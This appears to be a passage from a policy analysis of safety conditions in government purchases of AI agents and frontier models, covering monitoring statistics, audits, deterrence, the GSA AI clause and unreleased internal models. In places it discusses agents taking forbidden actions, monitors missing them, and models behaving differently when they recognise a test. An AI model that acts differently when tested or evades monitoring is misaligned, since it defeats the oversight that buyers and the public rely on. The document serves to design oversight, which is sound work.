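The large advantage of monitoring is the amount of data it produces. Suppose departments give an agent 100,000 tasks a day. If it takes a forbidden action once in 1,000 tasks, monitoring could catch about 100 cases on the first day. To support a limit of one in 100,000, a laboratory would need about 300,000 runs without a forbidden action, and the departments produce that many runs in three days. But by the time monitoring detects a failure, any harm has already happened, and the logs show only failures that leave a trace. A government can use monitoring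 to decide when to stop paying, but not as a replacement for a test before delivery.

### Errors in the test itself

The draft profile for an office agent allowed ten forbidden actions in 17,000 runs, and a simpler version required 2,995 clean runs. The simpler figure comes from a short formula. If an agent's true failure rate is r, the chance that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives

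n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 ÷ r.

For a rate of one in 1,000, this is about 3,000 runs.

The calculation assumes that the tester notices every forbidden action. No person will read all 17,000 long records of an agent's work, so another AI model will probably do most of the reading, and it will miss some forbidden actions. If it catches 80 percent of them, the simple test needs 3,744 clean runs instead of 2,995. The effect on the longer test is worse. An agent exactly at the limit commits 17 forbidden actions on average, but the model reading the records finds only about 14, which raises the agent's chance of passing from 5 percent to about 20 percent.

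The buyer can restore the original strictness by allowing seven recorded failures instead of ten, but more good agents would then fail. An agent with a third of the permitted failure rate would pass 91 percent of the time, down from 97 percent.

To make this correction, the buyer has to estimate what share of violations the reader misses. It can do this by planting forbidden actions in a few hundred records and counting how many the reader catches. The estimate will be too optimistic if real agents break rules in ways that nobody thought to plant. The reader will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags one clean run in 1,000, it will produce 17 flags in the full test, enough to fail a perfect agent. A person can review 17 flags in a day, so false alarms are much easier to fix than misses.

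Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and running more of the same test does nothing about that.

### The Orange Book

The US government has tried before to get more secure computers by testing commercial products. By 1970 the armed forces wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share without seeing each other's secrets. In 1972 an expert panel estimated that not having them cost $100 million a year. The Pentagon first paid contractors to develop secure systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria, test the products that computer companies chose to submit, and let agencies use the results to decide what to buy.

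The criteria came out in August 1983 and were called the Orange Book after the colour of their cover. A centre within the National Security Agency did the testing. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is a history by a participant who reviewed the criteria before publication. The table shows the classes and the totals of Lipner's yearly counts of completed evaluations.

| Class | Official name | Evaluations, 1984 to 1998 |
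|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal Protection | Class for products that met no higher standard |
| C1 | Discretionary Security Protection | 1 |
| C2 | Controlled Access Protection | 32 |
| B1 | Labeled Security Protection | 28 |
| B2 | Structured Protection | 6 |
| B3 | Security Domains | 5 |
| A1 | Verified Design | 4 |

In the C classes, users decide who can see their files. From B1 up, the system labels information by classification and prevents users and programs from passing it to people without clearance. The top classes mostly require stronger evidence that these controls work. Officials expected companies to reach C2 quickly, treat B1 as "training wheels", and then do the serious work at B2 and above.

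Evaluation was slow, and the centre completed only 20 evaluations in the seven years to 1990. Much of the trouble came from interpreting the criteria. An early draft had named real products as examples of each class, but the final version left them out. The criteria used a vocabulary that their writers shared from years of military research, so the people applying them had to work out what a phrase like "named objects" covered. The draft had listed IBM's RACF, a security product, as a candidate for C2, but it received only C1 in 1984, reportedly because it didn't keep leftover data from deleted files out of new ones. IBM's engineers thought that control would slow the system too much, but a competitor's product included it and got C2.

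Evaluators and companies argued over such points in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries. The evaluators also began demanding detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required little documentation at those levels. Companies hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but were useless to their own engineers.

A contract for an AI agent could avoid some of this by including worked examples. The government could publish a few hundred graded records showing which actions count as forbidden, and commit to judging later cases the same way. The developer should know before training starts, for instance, whether an agent breaks the rule by moving a protected record to another folder.

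In 1987 a federal committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The centre completed 56 evaluations between 1991 and 1998, with a peak of 17 in 1994, though several covered new versions of the same product. Lipner thinks the policy worked at this level, partly because most companies submitted their standard operating systems for C2 evaluation, so agencies could hardly avoid buying one.

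Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at the higher security levels, B2 and above. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security product in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 operating system for the personal computer and then gave it to a security consultancy. Commercial customers didn't want security labels, and a Navy research project found that a system using the underlying security model was almost unusable for military email. Lipner concludes that the government was too small a market to change how companies built their products.

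The C2 mandate shows that a purchasing rule can make testing routine, but it is doubtful that the testing made computers safer. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began finding security holes in commercial software, and evaluated products held up no better under attack than unevaluated ones. The features that C2 required are common today, but companies might have added them anyway. In 2014 the programme's American successor stopped broad evaluations of operating systems because the security benefit didn't justify the cost, and kept only narrow tests of particular features.

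Schaefer points out in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the seven classes had another limit, since they explicitly applied to standalone computers. Agencies were soon connecting their computers to networks. Testing one AI agent on its own has the same weakness if departments then run agents in teams.

### Self-declaration at the Pentagon

Since 2016 the Pentagon has required contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information on their own computers to meet 110 security requirements, such as controls on who can log in. For the first several years it mostly relied on the contractors' own statements that they complied, which is a cheaper way to check.

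Defence contractors reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a summary by the defence industry association NDIA. The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019), requested by the Secretary of Defense, lists deficiencies at nine contractors, including weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication and a failure to fix known vulnerabilities. Nine companies are too few to estimate how common such problems were across the industry. But the auditors also found that the Pentagon had no process for verifying compliance, according to the trade site MeriTalk, so it had no better estimate of its own.

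The replacement was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which combines several kinds of checking. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes its three levels:

- Level 1 covers basic contract information. The company assesses itself every year against 15 requirements.
- Level 2 covers more sensitive information and all 110 requirements. Some companies may assess themselves, but those with defence-related information need an accredited outside assessor every three years.
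- Level 3 covers the most critical information and adds 24 requirements. Government assessors do the checking, also every three years.

At every level, the company also has to affirm each year that it still complies.

The Pentagon set up the programme in 2020, but contractors objected to its complexity and to the cost of outside assessments. In November 2021 the Pentagon announced a simpler version, estimating that each assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768. It suspended its pilots while it wrote the rules, which officials expected to take 9 to 24 months, according to GovWin's *The Pentagon's Revised Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program*. The main rule took 35 months. The Pentagon could not begin putting the new requirements in contracts until 10 November 2025, more than six years after the audit.

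Outside assessments were due to become a general requirement for Level 2 a year later, but the Pentagon suspended that phase in July 2026. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said it did so because the costs were driving small companies away and there were too few assessors to meet the deadline (Lopez, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) puts the cost to small businesses at more than $7 billion.

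The shortage is plausible given how many companies need to be assessed. Infonaligy, which sells compliance services, reports the figures in the title of its page *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification*. GAO counted 92 authorised assessment firms in December 2025. To assess 76,598 companies every three years, each firm would have to do about 278 assessments a year, or more than one every working day.

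Summit 7, another compliance company, disputes that a shortage of assessors held the programme back. Its podcast *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren't Ready* argues that assessors had spare capacity throughout and that contractors weren't ready to use it. Both accounts could be right, since assessors can be idle while few companies are ready, then overwhelmed when a deadline forces the rest to apply. If Summit 7 is right about the contractors, that is further evidence against self-declaration, because many of them had for years held contracts that required compliance.

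For now, the Pentagon again relies mainly on declarations. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, advises that senior officials must still certify compliance every year, and that these certifications remain the government's main means of enforcement. Individual programmes may still demand an outside assessment. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half of the more than 1,100 responses to the department's request for views supported the pause. The respondents were largely companies that would have to pay for assessments. The Cyber AB, which also has an interest because it accredits assessors, told the department that nothing can substitute for third-party checks.

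The declarations don't seem to have become more reliable. In August 2026, contractors' self-assessment scores were at a record high, but many contractors doubted that their own scores were accurate (Poireault, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, 2026). In late October, a Pentagon task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

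A purchase commitment for frontier models would have a much smaller capacity problem than the Pentagon's, because it would involve perhaps six suppliers instead of tens of thousands. If each supplier needed 20 auditors for three months a year, the programme would take 30 person-years of work annually. These auditors would still be hard to find, since developers want to hire them too.

CMMC still uses a version of the security requirements that the government's standards agency replaced in May 2024. According to GAO, revising the training and examinations for assessors could take up to another year once the Pentagon adopts the new version. Such slow updating would be a bigger problem for AI, because a test that stayed the same for that long would probably be obsolete.

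### What government laboratories can test

CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain are the obvious candidates to test AI models for government buyers, since they already test frontier models under agreements with the developers. They have concentrated on dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and on how easily users can get around a model's safeguards.

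AISI is larger than CAISI. Britain started AISI's predecessor in 2023 with £100 million, and by the end of 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024.

Thirty models in about two years is about 15 a year. Under the draft profile, six developers making two first attempts each would need 12 tests a year, which AISI could probably manage. But if each developer also updated its agent every month, the laboratory would have to run another 72 tests a year. It could do this only by automating most of the work, which is feasible for a fixed set of office tasks but much harder for the expert testing these institutes are known for.

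Another problem is that the existing capability tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous when a skilled person pushes it to, but a buyer of office agents needs to know how often the agent does something forbidden when nobody asks it to. AISI's study of cheating on cybersecurity tasks came closer to measuring this.

A laboratory that works for the government can also come under pressure to pass a product the government badly wants. Both vaccine programmes gave the safety decision to a body that wasn't doing the buying. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry, and AISI is part of the British department that is buying AI chips. A government could reduce this pressure by publishing each test result on a fixed date, before officials decide whom to pay.

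### Auditing the developer

A buyer who tests the delivered agent learns little about how the developer protects the model's weights, or what it does with models it never sells. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that private auditors examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI systems, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. The auditors would verify the developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from the proposal.

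The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence they can support. At the first level, which represents the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the baseline for frontier AI. At the second level, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's claims and assess risks across the company. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible, and only the fourth could rule out serious deception by the company.

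A government writing a contract now could use the first level to check a score on a fixed test, as long as the auditors ran the test themselves. It would want the second to check claims about how a developer trained its model or guarded the weights. If it required the fourth, the equivalent of an A1 computer, probably nobody would bid.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because the model and the software around it change and people use it in new ways. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those change. Slow-moving matters, such as a company's safety culture, would get periodic deep reviews. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the model for unexpected changes in behaviour.

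A supplier that runs the model on its own computers could change it without telling the department. To help detect this, the department could send the agent a few hundred secret tasks each week and compare the results with those from the version that passed. These checks would quickly reveal big changes, but not a rise in forbidden actions from one in 3,000 to one in 1,000, so the department would still need to run the full test after an update.

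A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a friendly one. To improve auditors' incentives, Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop around, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. They also want a body that supervises auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Under a purchase commitment, the government could more simply pay the auditors itself and assign them to developers by lot, using 2 percent of a $500 million fund, or $10 million.

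Brundage and colleagues also recommend that government procurement rules require frontier developers to have explicit insurance cover for AI-related risks. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has its own reason to check the developer's claims. But insurers have little history to use in pricing rare AI failures, and some have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from coverage altogether.

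Even good auditors depend heavily on what developers let them see. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments today use only public information and products. Such information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its results generalise, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. Developers who grant deeper access can still strongly influence an assessment's timing, its scope and what gets published.

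### When imperfect checks still deter

Despite these limits, a safety condition that nobody can fully verify can be useful, because a check can change what developers do beforehand even if it doesn't catch every violation. If the only purpose of a check were to sort safe models from unsafe ones, a sceptic could reasonably argue that such a condition is worthless, or even harmful because it gives an unsafe model an official certificate.

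Suppose a developer can save S by skipping safety work that the contract requires. If the buyer concludes that it broke the terms, it loses L. Let d be the chance that the buyer catches a developer that skipped the work, and f the chance that it wrongly accuses one that did everything properly. A developer that cares only about money will do the work if

(d − f) × L > S.

For example, a contract might be worth $100 million and the required safety work might cost $20 million. If an audit catches 40 percent of violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest developers, skipping the work adds (0.40 − 0.05) × $100 million, or $35 million, to a developer's expected penalty. That is more than the work costs, so the developer does better by doing it. If the audit catches only 20 percent of violators and wrongly flags the same 5 percent of honest developers, the added penalty falls to $15 million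 and the developer does better by skipping the work. An audit that flags developers at random has no effect, however harsh the penalty, because it flags violators and honest developers at the same rate.

The risk of a false accusation also gives an honest developer in this example an expected loss of $5 million, so it will either want compensation or not take part. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, which should reduce f, the rate of false accusations. The buyer could also repeat the test with new tasks before rejecting a developer.

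A larger L can make up for a small d. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, so an annual certification by a senior official can have some force even when the government rarely checks. If the whole $100 million counted as the loss, a 10 percent chance of having to pay $300 million would be an expected cost of $30 million, enough to deter a company from making a false claim to save $20 million. The government must prove that the company knew its claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, so the Act doesn't punish honest mistakes.

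Paying over time gives the buyer more chances to catch a violation. Suppose the government pays the $100 million in four annual instalments, each after a new audit, and permanently stops paying if the developer fails one. The table compares this with a single payment after a single audit.

| | One audit, one payment | Four audits, four payments |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment to an honest developer | $95 million | $88 million |
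| Expected payment to a developer that skips the work | $60 million | $33 million |
| Reward for doing the work | $35 million | $55 million |

The four payments deter much better, at some cost to honest developers. The calculation assumes that the audits are independent. If an auditor uses the same method every year and the method has a blind spot, a developer that passes the first audit will pass them all. The government should therefore change the auditors or the test between audits. Instalments also delay payment, which is harder on a start-up than on a large company.

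A clawback clause, which lets the government recover money it has already paid, is useful when evidence of a violation arrives late. If the first audit catches 40 percent of violators and later monitoring catches 30 percent of the rest, the clause raises a violator's chance of losing the money from 40 to 58 percent. It only works if the developer still has the money, so with a small or heavily indebted company, the government would do better to hold back part of the payment until the monitoring period ends.

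As with other payments, clawback shouldn't depend on how many incidents a developer reports. The contract could let a developer keep the money if it discloses a fault promptly and fixes it, and require repayment if it hides the fault or lies about a test.

Deterrence affects only a developer's choices, so it does little about faults the developer doesn't know about. A developer can meet every term of the contract and still deliver an agent with a dangerous tendency that no test has exposed. The threat of losing $100 million is also a weak safeguard against a failure that could cost the public billions. Where an agent's actions could have consequences that large, the buyer should restrict its permissions, even if it has passed every check.

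## Which conditions affect how a model is developed

A developer can pass every check in a contract without changing how it trains its models. Whether it has to change more than the government's own copy depends on what the contract's conditions cover. A condition can apply to the copy the government receives, to every copy of that model, to the training process, or to the whole firm, including its unreleased models. The table gives a sample clause for each, written for the office agent in the imagined $500 million commitment.

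| What the condition applies to | Sample clause | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The delivered copy | The agent must get an official's approval before it deletes a protected record. | Sell everyone else an agent without the approval step |
| Every copy of the model | The supplier must not offer any customer a version of this model that fails the government's test. | Train its next model as it likes |
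| The training process | The supplier must run the government's test every month during training, and must investigate any rise in forbidden actions before it continues. | Train a separate model for other customers without these tests |
| The firm | The supplier must let CAISI test any model that more than 50 of its staff use, whether or not it plans to sell that model. | Turn down the contract |

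A clause about the delivered copy can still change training if the developer has no cheaper way to comply, but often it does. In the draft profile for an office agent, the government tests the whole agent, including its monitoring software. If the model attempts a forbidden action in one run in 100 and the monitoring blocks nine attempts in ten, the agent is exactly at the limit of one in 1,000. Slightly better monitoring would then get it through the test without new training.

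The government could give the developer a reason to change the model itself by adding a second test with the monitoring switched off and a limit of, say, one in 500. Departments would never use the agent without monitoring, so other customers, whose copies may have weaker monitoring or none, would get much of the benefit.

### From the first GSA draft to the clause in force

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that agencies across the US government can buy from. Its AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, is probably the broadest set of standard terms for federal purchases of AI models. GSA published a first draft in March 2026 and a revised one in June. The final version took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, which lets GSA use the clause before completing formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting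 officers can also choose to add the clause to existing contracts.

The clause is mainly about protecting government data, and GSA narrowed its scope over the year. The March draft covered almost any AI that a contractor supplied or used in its work for the government, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The June draft covered only large language models that process government data, and exempted those inside common products such as word processors. The final clause covers AI-enabled document tools again. It applies when the government buys a chatbot, agent or similar system in which a language model is a material feature, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (the law firm Wiley, 2026). It would therefore cover the office agent.

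The table compares the March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with the terms now in force.

| Term | March 2026 draft | In force since October 2026 | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedence | The clause overrides conflicting policies and agreements of the contractor and its AI providers | The clause generally overrides conflicting contractor policies and terms of service | Delivered copy |
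| Notice of violations | Within 72 hours, for security incidents | Within 72 hours, for material violations of the clause | Delivered copy |
| Notice of model changes | Within seven days of identifying a change that weakens guardrails, increases bias or makes output less truthful | Much the same | Delivered copy, and any other copy that gets the same update |
| Access to a successor model | Reasonable efforts to give 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one | The same, with a weaker duty when another firm retires the model | The next delivered copy |
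| Buyer-run tests | The government may run its own tests on the system its staff use | Much the same | Delivered copy |
| Accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to develop a truthful, neutral system | "Reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model for accuracy | Training process |
| Flow-down | The contractor answers for every firm that provides, operates or licenses the AI | The contractor passes terms on to subcontractors that handle government data | Decides which firms must follow the other terms |

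The notice of model changes is the term closest to a safety condition, but it is weaker than it looks. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the seven days for reporting a change start when the contractor identifies it, so the notice is not advance warning. A contractor that never looks for changes in its model's behavior also has nothing to report. Suppose departments give an agent 100,000 tasks a day, and an update raises its rate of forbidden actions from one in 3,000 tasks to one in 1,000. In the seven days that the contractor has to report the change, the agent takes about 700 forbidden actions instead of about 233.

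The department gets access to a successor model thirty days before the switch, which is enough time to run the draft profile's 17,000 situations at under 600 a day. But by then the developer has finished training the successor. If the successor fails, the department can look for another supplier. The developer may retrain the model to keep the business, but the clause doesn't require it to.

A department that buys through an integrator, a firm that builds products on another company's model, has even less protection. When the developer retires the model, the integrator must pass on the notice within five business days and use best efforts to provide the successor. Anthropic, for example, gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, according to Zava. An integrator that took all five business days would have left its customers about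 54 days, which is enough for the tests if the successor is already available.

The buyer-run tests are an evaluation condition with no pass mark. The government can penalize the contractor at its discretion by suspending use of the model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the problem. If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor may also owe the cost of removing the system, up to 25 percent of the order's value.

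The government tests the system as its own staff use it, so a contractor could respond by adjusting only the government's settings. A developer that sells the same version to everyone would be more likely to fix the model, and the fix would then reach all its customers. The clause allows the developer to make either change.

### The one term that mentions training

Under the accuracy term, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This is the clearest case of the clause applying to training, and it shows that GSA is willing to set training requirements in a purchase contract. Adding a low rate of forbidden actions to the list of priorities would take few extra words.

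Checking compliance with such a term is harder. The government can ask for documents and testing methods, but the June draft expressly excused contractors from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A developer could meet a duty of reasonable effort by describing what it already does. To change how a model is trained, the clause would have to require something an outsider could check, such as test results from fixed points in the training run.

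Terms about training also give officials influence over content. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, considers the final wording much better than the drafts but warns that an administration could still interpret it broadly to press a political agenda on vendors (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). A vaguely worded safety term would carry the same risk, which is another reason to tie safety terms to a published test.

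### Following the data or the developer

The flow-down terms changed the most. In June GSA proposed separate clauses for four roles: developing a model, operating it, integrating it into a product and delivering the finished service. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes how these clauses could have imposed obligations on companies that had never considered themselves government contractors. A prime contractor, the firm that deals directly with the government, could show compliance by passing the terms on to the firms below it or collecting signed attestations from them.

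*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes objections from companies at both ends of the supply chain. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other firms' models, called it irrational to hold a platform to standards for models it doesn't control. Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models, proposed that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." It argued that the publisher of an open-weight model may never receive any government data and couldn't comply, so the terms would shut the publisher out of federal work.

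GSA largely adopted that principle. The final clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that handles government data, and only subcontractors have to accept the terms. This is sensible for a clause about protecting data, because a firm that never sees the data can't leak it.

A clause that applies only to firms handling government data is poorly suited to safety, because a safety condition is supposed to influence choices made by the firm that trained the model, whether or not that firm handles the data. If an integrator downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers for a department, the integrator has to follow the clause, although it can do little to change the model's behavior beyond adding filters and some further training. The developer has no obligations under the clause. The developer of a closed model usually runs the model itself and so handles the data, which means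 the clause applies to it.

A purchase commitment that aimed to change training would therefore need its own flow-down rule, based on who developed the model. The Department of Energy's 2026 clause on "unbiased" AI comes close to this, since according to Tillipman it flows down to subcontractors at all tiers. Even where no rule requires flow-down, a prime contractor that certifies compliance has good reason to demand commitments from the model's developer, because it can face a False Claims Act case if a supplier's failure makes the certificate false.

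### Whether vendors would have had to disable safeguards

The March draft required that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" or to conduct analyses because of its supplier's discretionary policies, a requirement that alarmed people who wanted safer models. The draft also gave the government a licence to use the system for any lawful purpose, and its precedence term would have overridden a developer's usage rules where they conflicted with the clause.

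The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, read the sentence as requiring companies to disable any safety guardrails that might block a government request (*Tech Nonprofits to Feds*, 2026). EFF saw the draft as an attempt to prevent a repeat of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance.

EFF's statement leaves out the limit GSA added next, that the rule did not require a supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights. If an agency had asked for a profile of a protester's friends, the supplier would have had to remove a filter outside the model that blocked the request under company policy, but would not have had to retrain a model that declined because of its training. The rule applied only to the delivered copy, and it might have encouraged developers to build their safeguards into the weights, where the government couldn't require their removal.

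So EFF was right about filters and usage rules, which are a large part of how developers prevent misuse, but the draft wouldn't have removed every safeguard. It also fitted badly with the requirement to give notice of model changes, because a contractor could in principle have had to switch off a filter and then report within seven days that its guardrails were weaker.

Lawyers disagree about whether the June draft kept the ban on refusals. Pullin and colleagues, of Jenner & Block, write that it dropped both the ban and the licence for any lawful purpose. Letson and colleagues, of Holland & Knight, agree that GSA narrowed the licence but list the ban among the provisions that stayed largely the same.

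The final clause seems to have resolved the dispute in favour of safeguards, though the evidence is indirect. Will's account of the final terms mentions no ban on refusals. In October, EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, thought the government was moving in the right direction and was still worried only about its right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". EFF would probably have objected again if the ban had survived.

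An official might still argue that a model breaches the accuracy term if it refuses factual questions about making a pathogen, because the term covers training a model "to respond to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". The term requires only reasonable efforts, so a contractor could reply that refusing such questions is reasonable. A safety clause could remove the doubt by listing the refusals that the government accepts.

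### Voluntary tests before release

Unlike the GSA clause, CAISI's agreements with developers cover models that are not yet for sale. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, and had renegotiated its original agreements to fit the current administration's AI policy.

Testing before launch can lead to changes in the model if the developer has time to make them. If CAISI finds a fault six weeks before launch, the developer can add training or tighten the filters for every customer. But CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary, so a developer that doesn't want faults found can withhold a model from testing or submit it late.

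The June 2026 executive order adds a more formal process for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", and a developer may ask for that decision while the model is under development. The government gets early access to the model for up to 30 days, whereas an earlier version of the order allowed 90. The model then goes to trusted partners, which the developer helps choose, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

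Although the order disclaims any licensing regime, OpenAI promised to take part within days, as Tillipman reports.

These arrangements mostly apply to a finished model. Thirty days might be enough to find and patch a serious fault, but it is hardly enough to repeat a training run that took months. Tillipman describes the covered label as something close to a classified risk label, which marks a model as capable enough to need special handling. It isn't a safety grade, so a developer can't get a better label by making its model safer.

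According to Will's report, White House officials said in August that the government would review only closed models for security risks, not open-weight ones, though this could change. Excluding open-weight models is odd if the aim is to catch dangerous models early, because a developer can fix a closed model after release but can't recall an open one.

### How a voluntary test becomes a condition of sale

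Tillipman describes three routes by which federal purchasing could make these tests compulsory:

- Congress could pass a law that requires agencies to buy only from developers that take part. Section 508, the accessibility rule, is the model for this.
- The president could issue an order, which the White House budget office and acquisition officials then turn into purchasing rules. The Department of Energy's clause came about this way. Its officials treat compliance with the "unbiased" AI principles as material to whether a company can win a contract and get paid.
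- An agency could act alone. It could give bidders credit for taking part when it scores their proposals, or consider participation when it decides whether a company is responsible enough to hold the contract. A prime contractor could demand the same from its suppliers.

The last route can work without any single agency announcing a mandate. If an agency awards five points out of 100 for participation, a bidder that scores 80 without those points loses to a participating bidder that scores 76 on everything else and 81 in total. After losing a few contracts this way, most developers would take part.

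The main precedent is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which sets a common security baseline for cloud services. It began as guidance from the budget office on how agencies should authorise these services. Agencies relied on it because few could assess a cloud provider alone, and it soon became a practical requirement for selling to the government. Congress later wrote it into law. Agencies are even less able to test a frontier model, so they have the same reason to rely on a central process. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, the GSA platform through which agencies try out and adopt AI models.

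FedRAMP is good evidence that a voluntary review can become a requirement, but much weaker evidence that the requirement would change how developers train models. Agencies authorise a cloud service under FedRAMP, and a provider can meet the baseline for the service it sells to the government without changing its other products. If agencies require only participation in CAISI's tests, a developer can do badly on them and still meet the condition.

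The proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation is stronger, because it makes federal contracts depend on a green light for release. A developer that failed the evaluation would lose its federal sales until it fixed the model, so it would have a reason to run similar tests during training. If the evaluators tested only the version meant for agencies, the developer could fix only that version. But if the green light covered release to anyone, the developer would risk its federal contracts whenever it launched a model commercially.

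### Standards that developers cannot see

Tillipman's strongest objection to the June order concerns secrecy. Nobody outside the process can see the threshold for a covered model, and the government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The order gives developers no rights they could enforce in court. A company that loses a contract could challenge the published terms of the competition, but probably not the classified benchmark behind them. Tillipman also recounts a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect.

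Some secrecy is justified because a benchmark for cyberattacks may reveal real methods of attack, and developers would soon train their models on any published questions. Tillipman accepts both points and wants to keep the test questions confidential while publishing the method and the meaning of the label. CAISI would run the public standard, accredited outside assessors would do much of the testing, and the NSA would contribute classified threats in an annex.

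The case for publishing the standard is even stronger if the aim is to change training. A developer that doesn't know what counts as a failure can't aim to avoid one, so the test can only accept or reject a finished model. Under the draft profile, the threshold would be public and the bank of test situations private, so developers would know what to aim for but couldn't train on the specific situations.

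### Models that nobody offers for sale

All of these conditions take effect only when a developer sells or releases a model. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far stronger than those they sell. A developer can use such a model internally for months without triggering any of the conditions.

Suppose a developer finishes training a powerful model in January and gives its researchers access in February. In September it releases a smaller model that it trained using the stronger one. Under a rule that requires testing 30 days before release, the government runs its first test in August, on the smaller model. By then the company's researchers have been using the stronger model for six months.

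The GSA clause would not help, because it doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only on its own systems. Will notes that a contracting officer can specify internal tools that the clause should cover, so an officer could in theory name a developer's unreleased model. But most of the clause's terms would make little sense for such a model, since they concern government data that it never receives. CAISI can test unreleased models under its agreements, but only those that developers choose to submit. The June order's 30-day period comes before trusted partners get access, so it never begins for a model that stays inside the company.

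A purchase contract can most easily set conditions on models that helped to make the product. If an unreleased model generated the delivered agent's training data, wrote its code or graded its behaviour, faults in that model could have passed into the agent. A buyer could require the developer to list every such model, describe what it did and provide its test results, much as a car maker might ask a parts supplier about its machine tools. This condition would probably cover many of a developer's strongest models, because those are the most useful for building others.

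Security is also fairly easy to include. The developer could promise to protect the weights of all its models to the same standard as those of the model it sells to the government. It probably uses much of the same staff and equipment to protect them all, and a thief who broke in through a poorly guarded research model might also reach the government's agent.

Requiring tests of every powerful internal model, as in the sample clause for the firm, is more demanding. The contract would have to define a model, which is hard because a training run produces many intermediate versions, and a developer can combine or adjust them within a day. If every version needed a test, research would stop. The sample clause avoids this by covering only models that at least 50 staff can use, but a developer could then give 49 people access to a very dangerous model without testing it. A better rule might consider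 both the number of users and what the model can do, such as whether it can change the company's own code without a person's approval.

A government could go further and ask the developer not to use the model until it passes. The developer would then have to give up some of its best research tools for the sake of one customer.

### Enforcing conditions on the firm

A buyer can't test a model that it never receives, so it would have to rely on company records, interviews and signed declarations. Auditors can also check whether the developer's declared models account for the computing power it used. If the declared training runs account for 70 percent of a year's use, auditors can ask the developer to explain the other 30 percent. Much of that would be ordinary experiments and serving customers, but a frontier training run is so large that it would be difficult to hide among them, and many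 employees would know about it.

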